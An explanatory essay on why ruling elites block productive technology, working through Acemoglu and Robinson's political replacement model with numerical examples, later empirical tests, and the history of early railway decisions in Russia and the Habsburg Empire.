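# When ruling groups block productive technology to protect their control

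## Why would a ruler refuse a technology that makes the country richer?

Political blocking of technology is the use of state power to keep a productive technology out of a country because it threatens the people in charge. Economists and historians have used it to explain why railways came late to imperial Russia and the Habsburg Empire, and why printing in Arabic script came late to the Ottoman Empire, though specialists dispute much of this. A ruling group, or elite, is anyone who holds political power and can decide, or strongly influence, whether a technology is allowed. It may be a monarch and court, a landowning class or a governing party.

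Rulers live on taxes, and a richer country yields more tax, so even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects should want them to be productive. Yet some nineteenth-century governments ruled countries that lagged far behind in industry. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) starts from estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch of industrialisation per head, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. In 1800 Germany stood at 8, Austria-Hungary at 7 and Russia at 6. By 1913 Germany had reached 85, Austria-Hungary 32 and Russia 20. Coal, schooling or geography might explain much of that gap, and the figures alone cannot show the cause. Acemoglu and Robinson claim that the governments of the slower countries obstructed industrialisation and had a reason to do so.

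### Why the winners cannot buy the ruler's consent

In principle, the people who gain from a new technology could pay the ruler to accept it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach the arrangement with the largest total gain, whoever starts out with the legal rights, because those who gain most can pay the others to agree. The "political Coase theorem" extends this argument to government. It holds that if bargaining costs nothing, a society will adopt efficient policies however it distributes power.

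Suppose a country produces 100 a year and its ruler takes 30. New machinery would raise output to 150 and, at the same tax rate, his income to 45. If his hold on power were secure, he would welcome the machines. But suppose they also cut his chance of keeping power from 90% to 50%. His expected income is then 22.5 with the machines and 27 without them, so he refuses, and the country gives up 50 in output to spare him an expected loss of 4.5. The weakness in this argument is that a pension should solve the problem. If the people who gain from the machines promised him 10 a year if he lost power, his expected income with the machines would rise to 27.5, and they could easily afford it.

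A ruler could be promised a pension for accepting a technology that threatens his power, but he could not enforce the promise after losing office. His successors would control the treasury and the army and have no reason to pay him. Acemoglu and Robinson base their argument on the lack of any credible way to compensate rulers after they lose power. Paying in advance might not help either. The ruler could take the money and ban the technology anyway, and if he kept his word, the next government could confiscate what he had saved.

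Promises by rulers fail too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) models an elite that cannot commit to leaving other people's earnings alone. In a version of the committee's model with illustrative numbers added, the elite is a fifth of the population, and each person owns an asset that earns 10 in the open economy or 6 in a hidden, informal one. The elite can seize everything that ordinary people earn in the open and half of what they earn in hiding. So long as revolt would destroy too much to be worth attempting, ordinary people hide their assets. Each keeps 3, each member of the elite ends up with 22, and average income is 6.8. If someone could enforce an agreement to split the gains from working in the open evenly between the two sides, each ordinary person would hand over 5 and keep 5, each member of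 the elite would get 30, and average income would rise to 10. Both groups would be better off, but they cannot get there on trust, because once the assets were in the open, the elite would do best to seize everything they earned.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which players reached better collective outcomes when the rules gave them more ways to bind themselves, even when that meant handing political power to someone else. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how tsars and sultans behaved, but it does support the most important step in the argument, that the deal fails because no promise can be enforced.

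### Blocking, restricting and reserving

A ruler who fears a technology can block it, restrict it, or reserve it. Blocking means using political power to stop anyone from adopting it, as when a king rejects every application to build a railway. Restricting means allowing some uses or users and forbidding others, such as permitting goods trains but not passenger trains. Reserving means that the ruler uses it himself while denying it to everyone else, as with a railway that carries only the army and the court.

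A ruler can block a technology, restrict its uses, or reserve it for himself, and these choices are often confused. Blocking gives up the whole economic gain. Restricting keeps some of it, and perhaps most of it if the uses that threaten his control differ from the profitable ones. Reserving can leave the ruler stronger than he was before the technology existed. It is also evidence of what he believes, since a court that runs its own railway can hardly think that railways do not work. The formal models of Acemoglu and Robinson allow only letting the technology in or keeping it out, so they cannot be used to predict when a ruler would prefer something in between.

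### Losing income and losing power

An older explanation of resistance to technology is that new machines ruin people who make their living from old ones, and those people fight back. The economic historian Joel Mokyr made this argument at length in 1990, with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery, as the most famous example. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) named this the economic-losers hypothesis and contrasted it with a political-losers hypothesis, in which resistance comes from groups that would lose power because of the technology.

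They had two objections to the older explanation. First, they could find few cases in which economic losers had stopped a major change, and the Luddites, for example, failed. Second, anyone powerful enough to ban a technology could tax it instead, and would earn more that way if the technology were productive enough. Suppose a minister earns 100 a year from the country's only cloth mill, and a rival arrives with looms so much better that a tax on the rival's sales would bring in 140. The minister does better by taxing the looms than by banning them, though he would prefer a ban if the tax would bring in only 80. Since people without power cannot block a technology and people whose power is secure would rather tax it, the ones likely to block it are those who hold power and expect the technology to take it from them.

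Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is Britain's landowners, who allowed industrialisation even though they stood to lose income from it, because they expected to keep control of Parliament.

This argument depends most on the assumption that rulers can tax the gains from new technology, which is open to challenge. A government with few officials may find it much easier to stop a machine at the border than to tax the profits it earns. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) recognized this problem but thought it minor, since a group able to ban a technology could presumably lobby for a share of the proceeds. Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) gives the income motive more weight, accepting that where taxes are blunt, a powerful elite may resist a technology merely because it reduces the earnings of businesses the elite controls. He treats the political motive as a separate mechanism, because good tax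 tools would let the elite take its share of the gains today, but it cannot count on staying in power to use them later.

The two motives, protecting income and protecting political power, are also harder to separate in historical cases than in theory. Acemoglu himself observes that economic and political power reinforce each other. If merchants grow rich while landowners grow poorer, the merchants will eventually enter government. A landowner who fights a railway to protect his rents may therefore also be protecting his seat in the upper house, and may not distinguish the two motives himself.

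### Arrow's replacement effect

In their 2006 article, Acemoglu and Robinson used the term "political replacement effect" for the loss a ruler expects because a new technology makes it easier to remove him. They took the name from industrial economics. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow compared the rewards of invention for a monopolist, whom no rival can challenge, with those for an inventor who sells to a competitive industry. If the monopolist earns 10 a year with the existing process and would earn 50 with a much cheaper one, the invention is worth 40 to him, because the new profits replace the old. An outside inventor has no old profits to lose. If the new process is cheap enough to drive the old one from the market, he can charge royalties worth the full 50. An invention that costs the equivalent of 45 a year to develop is therefore worth making for the outsider but not for the monopolist. Arrow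 proved that the outsider also has the larger incentive to make small improvements.

The borrowing is apt, but a ruler can fare worse than Arrow's monopolist. The monopolist always gains something from a cheaper process, though less than an outsider would, and would never refuse one that was free. A ruler can lose outright, because someone else may collect the new revenues. That is why Acemoglu and Robinson can set the cost of adopting the technology at zero and still find that some rulers refuse it.

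### Two economics prizes

Economists take the idea seriously, though the evidence for it is somewhat weaker than its standing suggests. Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity". The citation does not mention technology, but the prize committee's background paper has a section on the political replacement effect, which it distinguishes from Mokyr's account of interest groups protecting their incomes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote of the laureates' wider theory of institutional change that "there is not unequivocal empirical support", but found that several of its main tenets fit the data well. The statistical tests behind that verdict mostly concern whether riots, revolutions abroad and economic slumps lead elites to extend the vote. For evidence that rulers block technology,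 the committee relied on Acemoglu and Robinson's own historical narratives.

A year later half the prize went to Mokyr, "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress", and half to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their theory of growth through creative destruction, the process by which a better product drives out the firms that sell the old one. In its announcement, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warned that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless societies manage the resulting conflicts well. These opponents are economic losers, meaning that they resist a technology because it threatens their income. Both prizes therefore lend support to concern about resistance to technology, but they draw attention to different opponents, and neither award settles which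 has mattered more.

### What a claim of blocking has to show

Anyone who says that a ruling group blocked a technology is making three claims at once, and each can fail without the others.

A ruler can be said to have blocked a technology only if it was available and worth adopting in that country at that time. A railway that is profitable between two English cities may lose money in a sparsely populated province without roads, and a printing press is of little use where few people can read. Acemoglu and Robinson set the cost of adoption to zero to simplify their model, so that assumption should not be read as a finding about nineteenth-century Russia.

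To count as refusal, the rulers must also have acted against the technology, which may be absent for other reasons. Private investors may stay away because they expect the state to seize whatever they build, as the hidden assets in the committee's model suggest. A government can cause this without refusing anyone permission. Acemoglu describes another case, in which the elite would welcome new technology but its institutions are too top-down to allow the necessary experiments. His example is Chinese academia, where researchers appear to choose topics that please deans and party officials. In figures for output per head, either kind of country may look exactly like one whose ruler bans machines. Evidence of blocking has to be more specific, such as a decree, a refused charter or a confiscated press.

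Motive is the hardest of the three to establish. A case counts only if the rulers acted to keep control, and they may instead have been protecting a friend's monopoly, saving money, or obeying a sincere religious scruple. Their public statements are weak evidence either way, because a ruler who fears for his position has every reason to talk about morals or public order. Private letters and council minutes are better evidence, and so is the pattern of exemptions, since a government that worries about revolt will treat loyal and suspect users of the same machine differently. Acemoglu and Robinson cite one historian's judgement that Russian officials understood industry "might lead to social and political change", which is the right kind of evidence. They also say that their own explanation of why Russian and Habsburg elites resisted industry when British and German elites did not is "speculative".

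## Fear of losing power: the model of Acemoglu and Robinson

A ruler acts rationally if he rejects machinery because it would cut his chance of keeping power from 90% to 50%, but a theory has to explain those probabilities. In their 2006 article, Acemoglu and Robinson derive them from the behaviour of his subjects, who see whether he has adopted or blocked the technology and then keep or remove him. Their main result is that rulers with a very weak or very strong hold on power let the technology in, while those in between block it.

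### The order of moves

The model has a ruler, many citizens, and an endless line of people who would like to replace the ruler. Each citizen produces an amount A, which represents the state of technology. Acemoglu and Robinson use "technology" broadly, so A rises when a government sets up working courts or lifts a ban on trade, just as it does with a new machine. In every period, a better technology is available for free that would raise A to αA, where α is greater than 1. If α = 1.2, for example, adopting it raises output by a fifth.

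Events then follow a fixed order. The ruler decides whether to adopt the technology. The cost of replacing him is then drawn at random, and the citizens learn it before deciding whether to keep him. If they replace him, the new ruler makes his own decision about the technology. Whoever is then in power collects taxes. Citizens can always move to an informal economy, where they produce less and pay no tax. This limits how much a ruler can take, and every ruler taxes up to that limit. A ruler who is replaced receives nothing from then on.

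A new ruler always adopts the technology. He has just won power and faces no challenge until the next period, so the technology brings him revenue without threatening his rule. The citizens know this and take it into account when they decide whether to replace the current ruler.

Replacing a ruler reduces the country's output by a fraction z of A. This fraction can be negative, because a country may gain by removing an incompetent ruler. If the ruler has adopted the technology, a successor can't offer anything better, so the citizens replace him only when z is below zero. If he has refused it, a successor would adopt it, so the citizens replace him whenever z is below α − 1, the value of the technology to them. With α = 1.2, they will accept losing up to a fifth of output in the changeover.

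In the model so far, refusing the technology can only hurt a ruler, so no ruler would refuse. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore add an assumption they call "essential for our argument", that adopting the technology lowers z, the cost of replacing the ruler. If he adopts, z is equally likely to fall anywhere between μ − ½ and μ + ½, with an average of μ. If he refuses, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between γμ − ½ and γμ + ½, with an average of γμ. Here μ measures incumbency advantage, meaning whatever makes the present ruler costly to replace, and a low μ means fierce competition for his place. The number γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage adoption destroys. If γ = 3, replacing a ruler who refuses costs on average three times as much as replacing one who adopts, so adoption destroys two-thirds of his advantage. If γ = 1, adoption destroys none of it.

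### The condition for adoption

A ruler who adopts survives if z turns out to be above zero, which has a probability of ½ + μ. A ruler who refuses survives if z turns out to be above α − 1, which has a probability of ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Since a probability cannot be negative or exceed 1, Acemoglu and Robinson write P[ ] for a function that cuts whatever is in the brackets to lie between 0 and 1. Holding office is worth an amount proportional to output, so the ruler multiplies output by his chance of survival and adopts if

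αP[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)].

The tax rate and the weight the ruler gives to the future do not appear in this condition because each affects both sides equally. For example, six rulers might all have α = 1.2 and γ = 3 and differ only in μ.

| μ | Chance of survival if he adopts | Chance of survival if he refuses | Value of adopting against refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 against 0.30 | adopts |
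| 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 0.72 against 0.60 | adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 90% | 0.84 against 0.90 | blocks |
| 0.25 | 75% | 100% | 0.90 against 1.00 | blocks |
| 0.4 | 90% | 100% | 1.08 against 1.00 | adopts |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.20 against 1.00 | adopts |

The ruler at μ = 0.25 illustrates the political replacement effect. If he adopts the technology, z, the cost of removing him, may lie anywhere from −0.25 to 0.75, with a one-in-four chance that it falls below zero and the citizens remove him. If he refuses, z lies between 0.25 and 1.25, which is always more than the 0.2 that the technology is worth, so the citizens keep him. He refuses because a fifth more revenue does not make up for a one-in-four chance of losing everything.

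A weak ruler adopts because he has little advantage for the technology to destroy. At μ = 0.1, refusing makes him no safer, because the citizens' wish for a successor who would adopt cancels what he gains by avoiding turmoil, so he adopts for the extra revenue. At μ = 0, refusing makes him much less safe than adopting would. A very secure ruler adopts because the danger is small compared with the gain. At μ = 0.4, adopting exposes him to a 10% risk that he would not otherwise face, but the extra fifth of revenue outweighs that risk.

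In this example rulers block only when μ lies between 1/6 and 1/3. Acemoglu and Robinson's formula for the lower edge, γ > α + (3/2)(α − 1)/μ, would suggest on its own that the ruler at μ = 0.4 blocks too. The upper edge comes from the cap on probabilities. Once refusal makes a ruler completely safe, a larger advantage cannot make him any safer, but it continues to make adoption less dangerous, until he prefers to adopt. Economists call this relationship non-monotonic, because more security first turns rulers against the technology and then in its favour.

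The ruler's choice also depends on the size of the gain. At μ = 0.25 he refuses a technology that would raise output by 20% but would accept one that raised it by 30%, because the larger gain would bring him more revenue and make citizens more willing to depose him for withholding the technology. The ruler is therefore most likely to block modest improvements. This holds only if γ stays the same, and a technology that transforms the economy will probably also disrupt its politics more.

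A planner who cared only about total output would always adopt new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson show that this planner would also keep or dismiss rulers by the same rule as the citizens, so the ruler's refusal to adopt is the only source of waste in the model. At μ = 0.25 the citizens never find it worthwhile to replace a ruler who refuses, and output permanently stays at its current level. At μ = 0.2 they replace him in one period out of ten. His successor adopts the technology on arrival, then blocks every later one for the same reasons as his predecessor.

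### Why a technology would make a ruler easier to remove

Acemoglu and Robinson offer three possible justifications for assuming that γ exceeds 1. They do not choose among them, because the model depends only on what the three have in common.

In one of them, the technology enriches the ruler's rivals, as industrialisation enriched merchants and manufacturers, and the rivals use the money to compete for power. The more a challenger spends, the easier it becomes for everybody else to change rulers.

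Another explanation is that new technology makes it harder for a ruler to know where to station his troops. Suppose he has 10,000 men and knows from experience which two of his ten regions are dangerous. He puts 5,000 men in each, and a rising in either has, say, a 5% chance of success. If both regions rise, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10%. After a new technology arrives, two regions will again be dangerous, but he cannot tell which, so he puts 1,000 men in every region. If a rising against 1,000 men has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the two succeeds goes up to 36%. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explanation suits Russia and Austria-Hungary, whose rulers feared the workers of new industrial districts.

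The remaining explanation concerns the ruler's talents. He is in power because he beat earlier challengers under the conditions of the time. If abilities were distributed at random and he had beaten nine rivals, he would have a ten in eleven chance of beating the next. A big enough change in the economy would call for different abilities, again distributed at random, and his chance would drop to one in two.

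A ruler's response would depend on why he fears the technology, which Acemoglu and Robinson name as a subject for later work. If he fears richer rivals, he might allow the technology and give it to his allies. If he fears unrest in unexpected places, he needs more police, and a technology that moves troops quickly could protect him more than it endangers him. If his skills are suited to the old conditions, neither measure would help much.

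In the model, the danger is also brief. A ruler who adopts a technology and survives regains his full advantage in the next period if he refuses the next technology. This fits the story about soldiers, since the ruler will soon learn where the new trouble lies, but it fits the story about rivals badly, because merchants who have grown rich stay rich. If the loss of advantage lasted, a ruler would have more reason to block technology than the condition implies.

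### Rents, schooling and taxes

In the basic model, the ruler's only income is taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson then add political rents, R, the income and privileges he has only while in power. They are thinking mainly of what an aristocracy gets from land and unfree labour. These rents do not grow when technology improves. Acemoglu and Robinson also multiply each citizen's output by h, the schooling and skill of the workforce. A higher h raises what industry can produce but does not change the rents.

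Higher rents favour blocking and better schooling discourages it, as a single-period calculation shows. The secure ruler at μ = 0.4 has a 90% chance of survival if he adopts and is certain to survive if he refuses. With taxes of 100 and no rents, adopting is worth 0.9 × 120 = 108 and refusing is worth 100, so he adopts. If he also receives rents of 100, adopting is worth 0.9 × (120 + 100) = 198 and refusing is worth 200, so he blocks. If schooling then doubles, and his taxes double with it, adopting is worth 0.9 × (240 + 100) = 306 and refusing is worth 300, so he adopts again.

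The strength of this effect depends on how far ahead the ruler looks, because taxes keep growing with each new technology and rents do not. If he values next period's income at nine-tenths of this period's, then by Acemoglu and Robinson's formula the same ruler blocks new technology only when his rents are more than five times his taxes. Land rents can therefore explain stagnation only if they are very large or rulers are rather short-sighted.

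When the model includes rents, blocking can also end. Whenever citizens replace a ruler, his successor adopts a technology, output rises, and taxes grow relative to rents. Once output passes a certain level, no later ruler wants to block. Output reaches that level only if citizens replace rulers from time to time. The ruler at μ = 0.4 whose rents lead him to block faces no risk of replacement as long as he keeps blocking, so output never gets there.

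The claim about schooling is the least settled part. Acemoglu and Robinson treat schooling as given, but they remark that educated people may organise more easily against a ruler, which would give the ruler a reason not to educate them. Park (2025), in *Divergence of Modernization*, models this idea. Parents pay for schooling if the state is capable enough to make it worthwhile. Schooling raises output, but it also gives young people the civic commitment to join protests, which bring the regime down if enough of them take part. The ruler chooses between building up the state and enriching himself. He builds up the state while few people are educated and holds back once many are. Growth therefore comes before stagnation, the reverse of the order that rents produce in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Park's example is South Korea, where military governments expanded the universities and students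 helped to force free presidential elections in 1987.

Park also examines autocracies that later became democracies, which he assumes faced the most pressure from an educated middle class. In those countries, a rise in secondary schooling is associated with significantly slower growth than it is in lasting autocracies. He presents this as a description, not proof of cause, because he groups the countries by whether they later democratized. A regime already in trouble for other reasons could show the same pattern.

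In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the tax limit does not affect the basic condition for adoption. Once rents enter, a ruler who can collect more tax is more willing to adopt, because tax revenue then counts for more relative to the rents. Janus (2023), in *Technology adoption in autocratic economies*, argues the opposite, that a weak tax administration makes rulers more willing to adopt because they can raise more money only by enlarging the economy. Suppose that ousting the ruler would cost the citizens 30, so they tolerate him as long as he takes no more than that. A new technology would raise output from 100 to 120 but lower the cost of ousting him to 25. A ruler who can collect only a fifth of output takes 20 now and would take 24 with the technology, so he adopts it. A ruler who can collect two-fifths already takes 30, the most the citizens will tolerate, and could take only 25 with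 the technology, so he blocks it.

The difference arises because Janus's citizens rebel against a ruler who takes too much, while Acemoglu and Robinson's rebel against one who is holding the country back. In both models, oil and minerals make blocking more likely, because they give a ruler income that does not depend on his subjects' productivity. To support his model, Janus reports that autocracies that collect more tax have lower productivity relative to the United States. This correlation fits his model, but heavy taxes can lower productivity even if the ruler blocks no technology.

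### A foreign threat

The last extension adds a foreign power that may invade. Its technology is δ times as good as the country's was in the previous period, and φ measures how serious the threat is. The attack succeeds if the invader's strength, multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, exceeds the country's output. A defeated ruler loses everything, just as if his own people had deposed him. A ruler's chance of avoiding defeat is α/φδ if he has adopted and 1/φδ if he has not, capped at 1 in both cases.

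The ruler at μ = 0.25 blocked when he had only his subjects to fear. Suppose he now also faces a foreign invader, with φδ = 1.2. If he adopts, output rises just enough to make a successful invasion impossible, and adoption is still worth 0.9. If he blocks, his subjects will not remove him, but he escapes the invader with a probability of only 0.83, so blocking is worth 0.83 and he adopts instead. A much smaller threat would have been enough, since he prefers adoption once blocking carries a one-in-ten chance of a successful invasion.

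A foreign threat does not lead every ruler to accept new technology. If the technology raised output by only 5%, the same ruler would keep blocking it however strong the enemy became, because the gain would do too little to keep the enemy out. The extension also assumes that military strength equals the economy's total output. But a ruler who could buy modern rifles abroad, and leave his peasants as they were, would feel much less pressure to allow industry.

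### A ruler who decides alone and keeps nothing for himself

The model assumes that a ruler can keep a technology out of the whole country by refusing it. Nobody smuggles it in, no minister who would gain from it objects, and enforcement costs nothing. Frieden and Silve (2022), in *The political reception of innovations*, drop this assumption by including an informal sector where people can use an innovation out of the state's reach. Six features then determine what happens to an innovation: whether it is easy to hide, whether it is easy to copy, whether it competes with the elite's own sources of income, whether it affects many activities or few, whether it depends on a particular place, and whether it needs a large initial outlay. Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption is reasonable for a railway, which nobody can build in secret, but less so for a technology small enough to hide at home.

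A ruler may also be able to choose how secure he is. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that the German elite's security, and part of the British elite's, came from alliances with other groups, and they say their approach needs a theory of how such alliances form. This gap weakens the model. If a ruler with an intermediate level of security, who would block in the model, can bring manufacturers into his government, he can become secure enough to adopt the technology. Only rulers who could not find partners or would not accept their terms would then block, and the model does not identify those rulers.

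In Frieden and Silve's model, the elite can encourage an innovation, block it, take it over and run it, or let others run it and tax them. This elite wants income and has no fear of losing office, so the model does not show what a ruler who did fear it would choose, but the example at μ = 0.25 gives an indication. Suppose the ruler could use the new technology on his own estates, raising his revenue by 5% without giving his rivals anything, and that he would be as hard for his subjects to remove as before. This would be worth 1.05 to him, against 0.9 for general adoption and 1 for an outright ban. We should rarely expect a complete ban where rulers can reserve a technology for themselves in this way.

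Some technologies strengthen whoever holds power. Acemoglu and Robinson exclude these by requiring γ to be at least 1. The exclusion does little harm to their argument, since a ruler would always adopt such technologies, but it matters when people use the model to judge technology in general. In *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, Hariri and Wingender argue that rulers outside Western Europe entrenched themselves by quickly adopting advanced weapons. They conclude that economic development may therefore lead to democracy less readily there than in Western Europe.

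### Can the model fit any case?

Whether a ruler blocks technology depends on μ and γ, which nobody can observe. Acemoglu and Robinson infer them from political history, knowing what happened next. They count the British aristocracy as secure, although its powers were rather limited by European standards, because the House of Lords protected its interests and it gave up power slowly. They count the Russian tsar as insecure, although he appointed every minister and no policy could go ahead without his agreement. Both judgements may be right, but a reader who knew the two constitutions and nothing about the two economies might well have judged the tsar secure and the aristocracy insecure.

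Acemoglu and Robinson interpret Russia's defeat in the Crimean War in two ways. In one place they suggest that it increased the political threat to the monarchy and so lowered μ. In another they treat it as evidence of a foreign threat. A fall in μ can account for any outcome, since a ruler stops blocking if μ falls from 0.25 to 0.1 but starts if it falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Only the foreign threat gives a definite prediction, so the claim about μ adds nothing testable.

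The model contains seven quantities that can vary from country to country (α, γ, μ, R, h, φ and δ), and Acemoglu and Robinson apply it to five countries. With so few cases, a good fit is only weak evidence for the model. They acknowledge that their interpretations need statistical testing, which would first require measuring political competition and the attitudes of elites.

The theory predicts that a ruler will not block a technology that leaves his hold on power unchanged, and that higher rents will not make him more willing to adopt one. A historian with access to the archives could refute these claims. The non-monotonic result is harder to refute. In a 2002 draft, Acemoglu and Robinson used it to argue that there are two paths to development, one with strong checks on politicians, as in the United States, and another with elites who feel safe, as in Germany. A country that grows will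 usually seem to fit one of these paths in hindsight, so its growth is weak evidence for the result.

Acemoglu and Robinson later became more doubtful about development led by secure elites. In *Rents and Economic Development* (2019), they argue that elites create economic institutions that offer opportunity to most people only when society's collective action forces them to. They write that growth does happen under narrow, unchecked power, as it did in the Soviet Union from the late 1920s to the 1970s, but that it eventually reverses. By contrast, the secure ruler in their 2006 model voluntarily adopts every available improvement, including legal reforms, in every period.

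### Tests of the non-monotonic result

Assefa, Iona and Leonida (2024), in *Political competition and financial development*, test the result directly with yearly data on 127 countries from 1980 to 2020. They examine how political competition relates to financial development, roughly how easily someone with a sound project can raise money. Finance is a sensible place to look because an elite that wants to keep rivals down has good reason to limit their credit. They score competition from 1 to 10 with an index of how freely people can take part in politics, and they allow for lasting differences between countries. They find that finance is most developed where competition is very low or very high and least developed in between, as Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies. Their checks confirm that the relationship slopes down at the bottom of the scale and up at the top.

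The pattern changes in the rich democracies of the OECD, where intermediate levels of political competition are especially good for finance. The study's measures also do not match the theory closely. An index of open political competition does not measure how safe a ruler is, because a regime that bans all opposition may be secure or close to collapse. Assefa and colleagues use a corruption index as a proxy for political rents and an index of national capability as a proxy for foreign threat. The capability index combines such things as steel production, army size and population, so it measures a country's strength, which is nearly the opposite of how threatened it is. The U-shape is therefore better evidence than anything the study could find about rents or invasion.

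Besley, Persson and Sturm (2010), in *Political Competition, Policy and Growth*, found that American states where one party faced little competition had higher taxes, less public investment and slower income growth, and were less likely to have laws limiting the power of trade unions. They argue that parties in a close contest must court voters who have no party loyalty and want growth. If a party without serious opposition counts as a secure ruler, this finding contradicts Acemoglu and Robinson, who would expect such a party to welcome growth. If every American state counts as competitive by world standards, the finding covers only the more competitive half of their curve and agrees with them. Choosing between these readings would again require a measure of rulers' security, which nobody has.

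Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, compared democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian control, using data on about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024. Output per head was about 20% lower in the hybrids than in either of the others. The disruption of changing systems does not fully explain the gap, since hybrid regimes lasted almost 15 years on average and the gap remained when the researchers looked only at long-established ones. This is the best evidence that countries between autocracy and democracy do worse economically, but it does not show that their rulers block technology. Campos and colleagues point to other causes, including rival groups that each grab what they can while they can, and uncertain rules that deter investors.

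An older study, Grier and Munger (2006), followed 134 countries from 1950 to 2003 and found that growth in autocracies speeds up until a regime is about 35 years old and then slows down. If age is a fair sign of security, moderately secure regimes grow fastest, which is the opposite of what Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies. Age is a crude sign, since an old regime may be strong or worn out. But the scores for open competition used in the favourable studies measure μ no better, and none of the four studies has data on rulers' decisions about whether to let a technology in.

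## Railways in Russia and the Habsburg Empire before the 1850s

In most of Europe nobody could build a railway without the ruler's permission. The requests and the replies therefore went onto paper, and historians can look at the decisions themselves. Railways are also the main exhibit for the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the Russian and Habsburg governments kept them out for fear of revolution until a shock forced a change, which for the Habsburgs was the revolution of 1848 and for Russia defeat in the Crimean War (1853–56). (The Habsburg state was called the Austrian Empire in these years. It became Austria-Hungary only in 1867, and writers often use the later name too early.)

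Acemoglu and Robinson rely on several historians. Alexander Gerschenkron wrote in 1970 that the Austrian state came to regard railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Paul Gregory wrote that Russian officials before the 1850s expected that industry would gather rebellious workers in the cities and that railways would let them move about. Two quotations matter more because they are attributed to men who made the decisions. Count Egor Kankrin, finance minister to Tsar Nicholas I, supposedly turned down railway proposals because railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". Francis I, the Austrian emperor, supposedly refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Acemoglu and Robinson state that Russia built only one line in Nicholas's whole reign (1825–55) and that the first Habsburg line had to wait until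 Francis died in 1835.

### Where the two quotations come from

Acemoglu and Robinson give no source for Kankrin's words, but he expressed the same thought in different words in a diary he kept in the summer of 1840, when the tsar had sent him abroad for his health. The *Dorpater Tagesblatt*, a German-language newspaper in what is now Tartu, Estonia, published extracts in 1864. In Nuremberg Kankrin heard people complain that railways and a new canal were making money scarce. He wrote that railways would leave nations with painful after-effects, since they were worth having only in exceptional cases. He thought that too much ease of movement made an unsettled population more unsettled and was on the whole more an evil than a blessing. He added that nobody could fight the current of the age, although he had now and then done so successfully over railways.

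So the sentiment is authentic, but it is harder to decide whether it was a fear of revolution. Elsewhere in the diary Kankrin calls popular sovereignty a silly idea, insists that the masses must always remain under guardianship, and describes factory workers who depend on foreign sales as the most dangerous of the poor because they are the easiest to rouse. He could well have opposed railways on political grounds, yet his entry on railways starts with money and does not mention revolt. A month later, at the spa of Bad Gastein, he listed railways and canals among the unproductive ventures that cheap paper credit tempts people into. He conceded that railways were useful in particular cases, but thought such cases rare even in France and Germany. None of this explains why he opposed any particular Russian line, and a private note written on holiday is not proof that he rejected proposals because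 of the restlessness they would cause.

Acemoglu and Robinson take Francis I's words from an article that the historian Jerome Blum published in 1943, 108 years after the emperor died, so the remark is reported, though plausible. Herman Freudenberger, another historian they quote, found that from the 1790s high officials, with the young emperor's sympathy, opposed large enterprises and wanted to keep the population on the land because they thought factory workers would spread revolutionary ideas. But hostility to factories is compatible with many different railway policies, and Francis's government acted less consistently than the remark suggests.

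### Gerstner's proposal

According to Levin (2021), in *The First Main Line in Russia*, the Russian transport department first considered railways in July 1826 and rejected them as unprofitable and hard to keep running in winter. England had opened its first public steam line only the year before. Serious debate began in January 1835, when the Austrian engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner sent Tsar Nicholas I a plan for a railway from St Petersburg through Moscow to Kazan, with a branch to a southern port.

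In return, Gerstner wanted the sole right to build railways anywhere in the empire for 20 years, free state land, the power to set fares and choose routes, and permanent ownership of the lines, according to Kolpakov (2021), *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role*. Even a government that favoured railways might have refused these terms.

Count Toll, who ran the transport department and believed in canals, told Tsar Nicholas that his officials had already found railways pointless in a country with long waterways and a hard climate. Nicholas kept the question open. Two weeks later a commission of Toll's own engineers reported that the climate was no obstacle, but wanted horses to pull the goods trains. A committee of senior statesmen then met in February. It included Kankrin, the ministers of war and the interior, and Count Benckendorff, head of the political police.

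Kankrin led the opposition, and his objections were mostly economic. He argued that carrying goods by rail would cost too much, that locomotives would burn up the forests because Russia lacked coal, and that the army would need an enormous number of wagons that would stand idle in peacetime. He considered a railway to Kazan "several centuries premature". He also thought the country should develop its basic industries first, and *The Beginnings of Railways in Russia* cites the railway historian J. N. Westwood for his view that the capital would do people more good in agriculture. Kolpakov reports that Kankrin also expected public disorder if peasants lost the money they earned in winter by carting goods.

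Some of these arguments were weak. Shashkova (2017), in *Русский путь* ("The Russian Way"), points out that geologists had already explored the Donets and Kuznetsk coalfields. The worry about money was better founded. Nicholas's government had borrowed 42 million guilders abroad in 1828 to fight Turkey and another 40 million because of the Polish uprising of 1831, while the treasury's debt to a state bank rose from 19.2 million roubles in 1826 to 54 million in 1833. Building a railway would have immediately broken Kankrin's rule of living on the state's ordinary income and avoiding new loans.

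Most of the committee did not share his hostility and accepted that railways were useful in principle. Nicholas wrote on Gerstner's papers that he was convinced of the value of railways "as before" but doubted that Gerstner could raise the capital. According to Shashkova, the tsar then left his finance minister off the committee that considered the matter further. The statesman Mikhail Speransky had the most influence there. He wanted the government to back solid enterprises, because a spectacular failure would destroy the public's confidence in companies, and he thought Gerstner's plan was too big to be safe.

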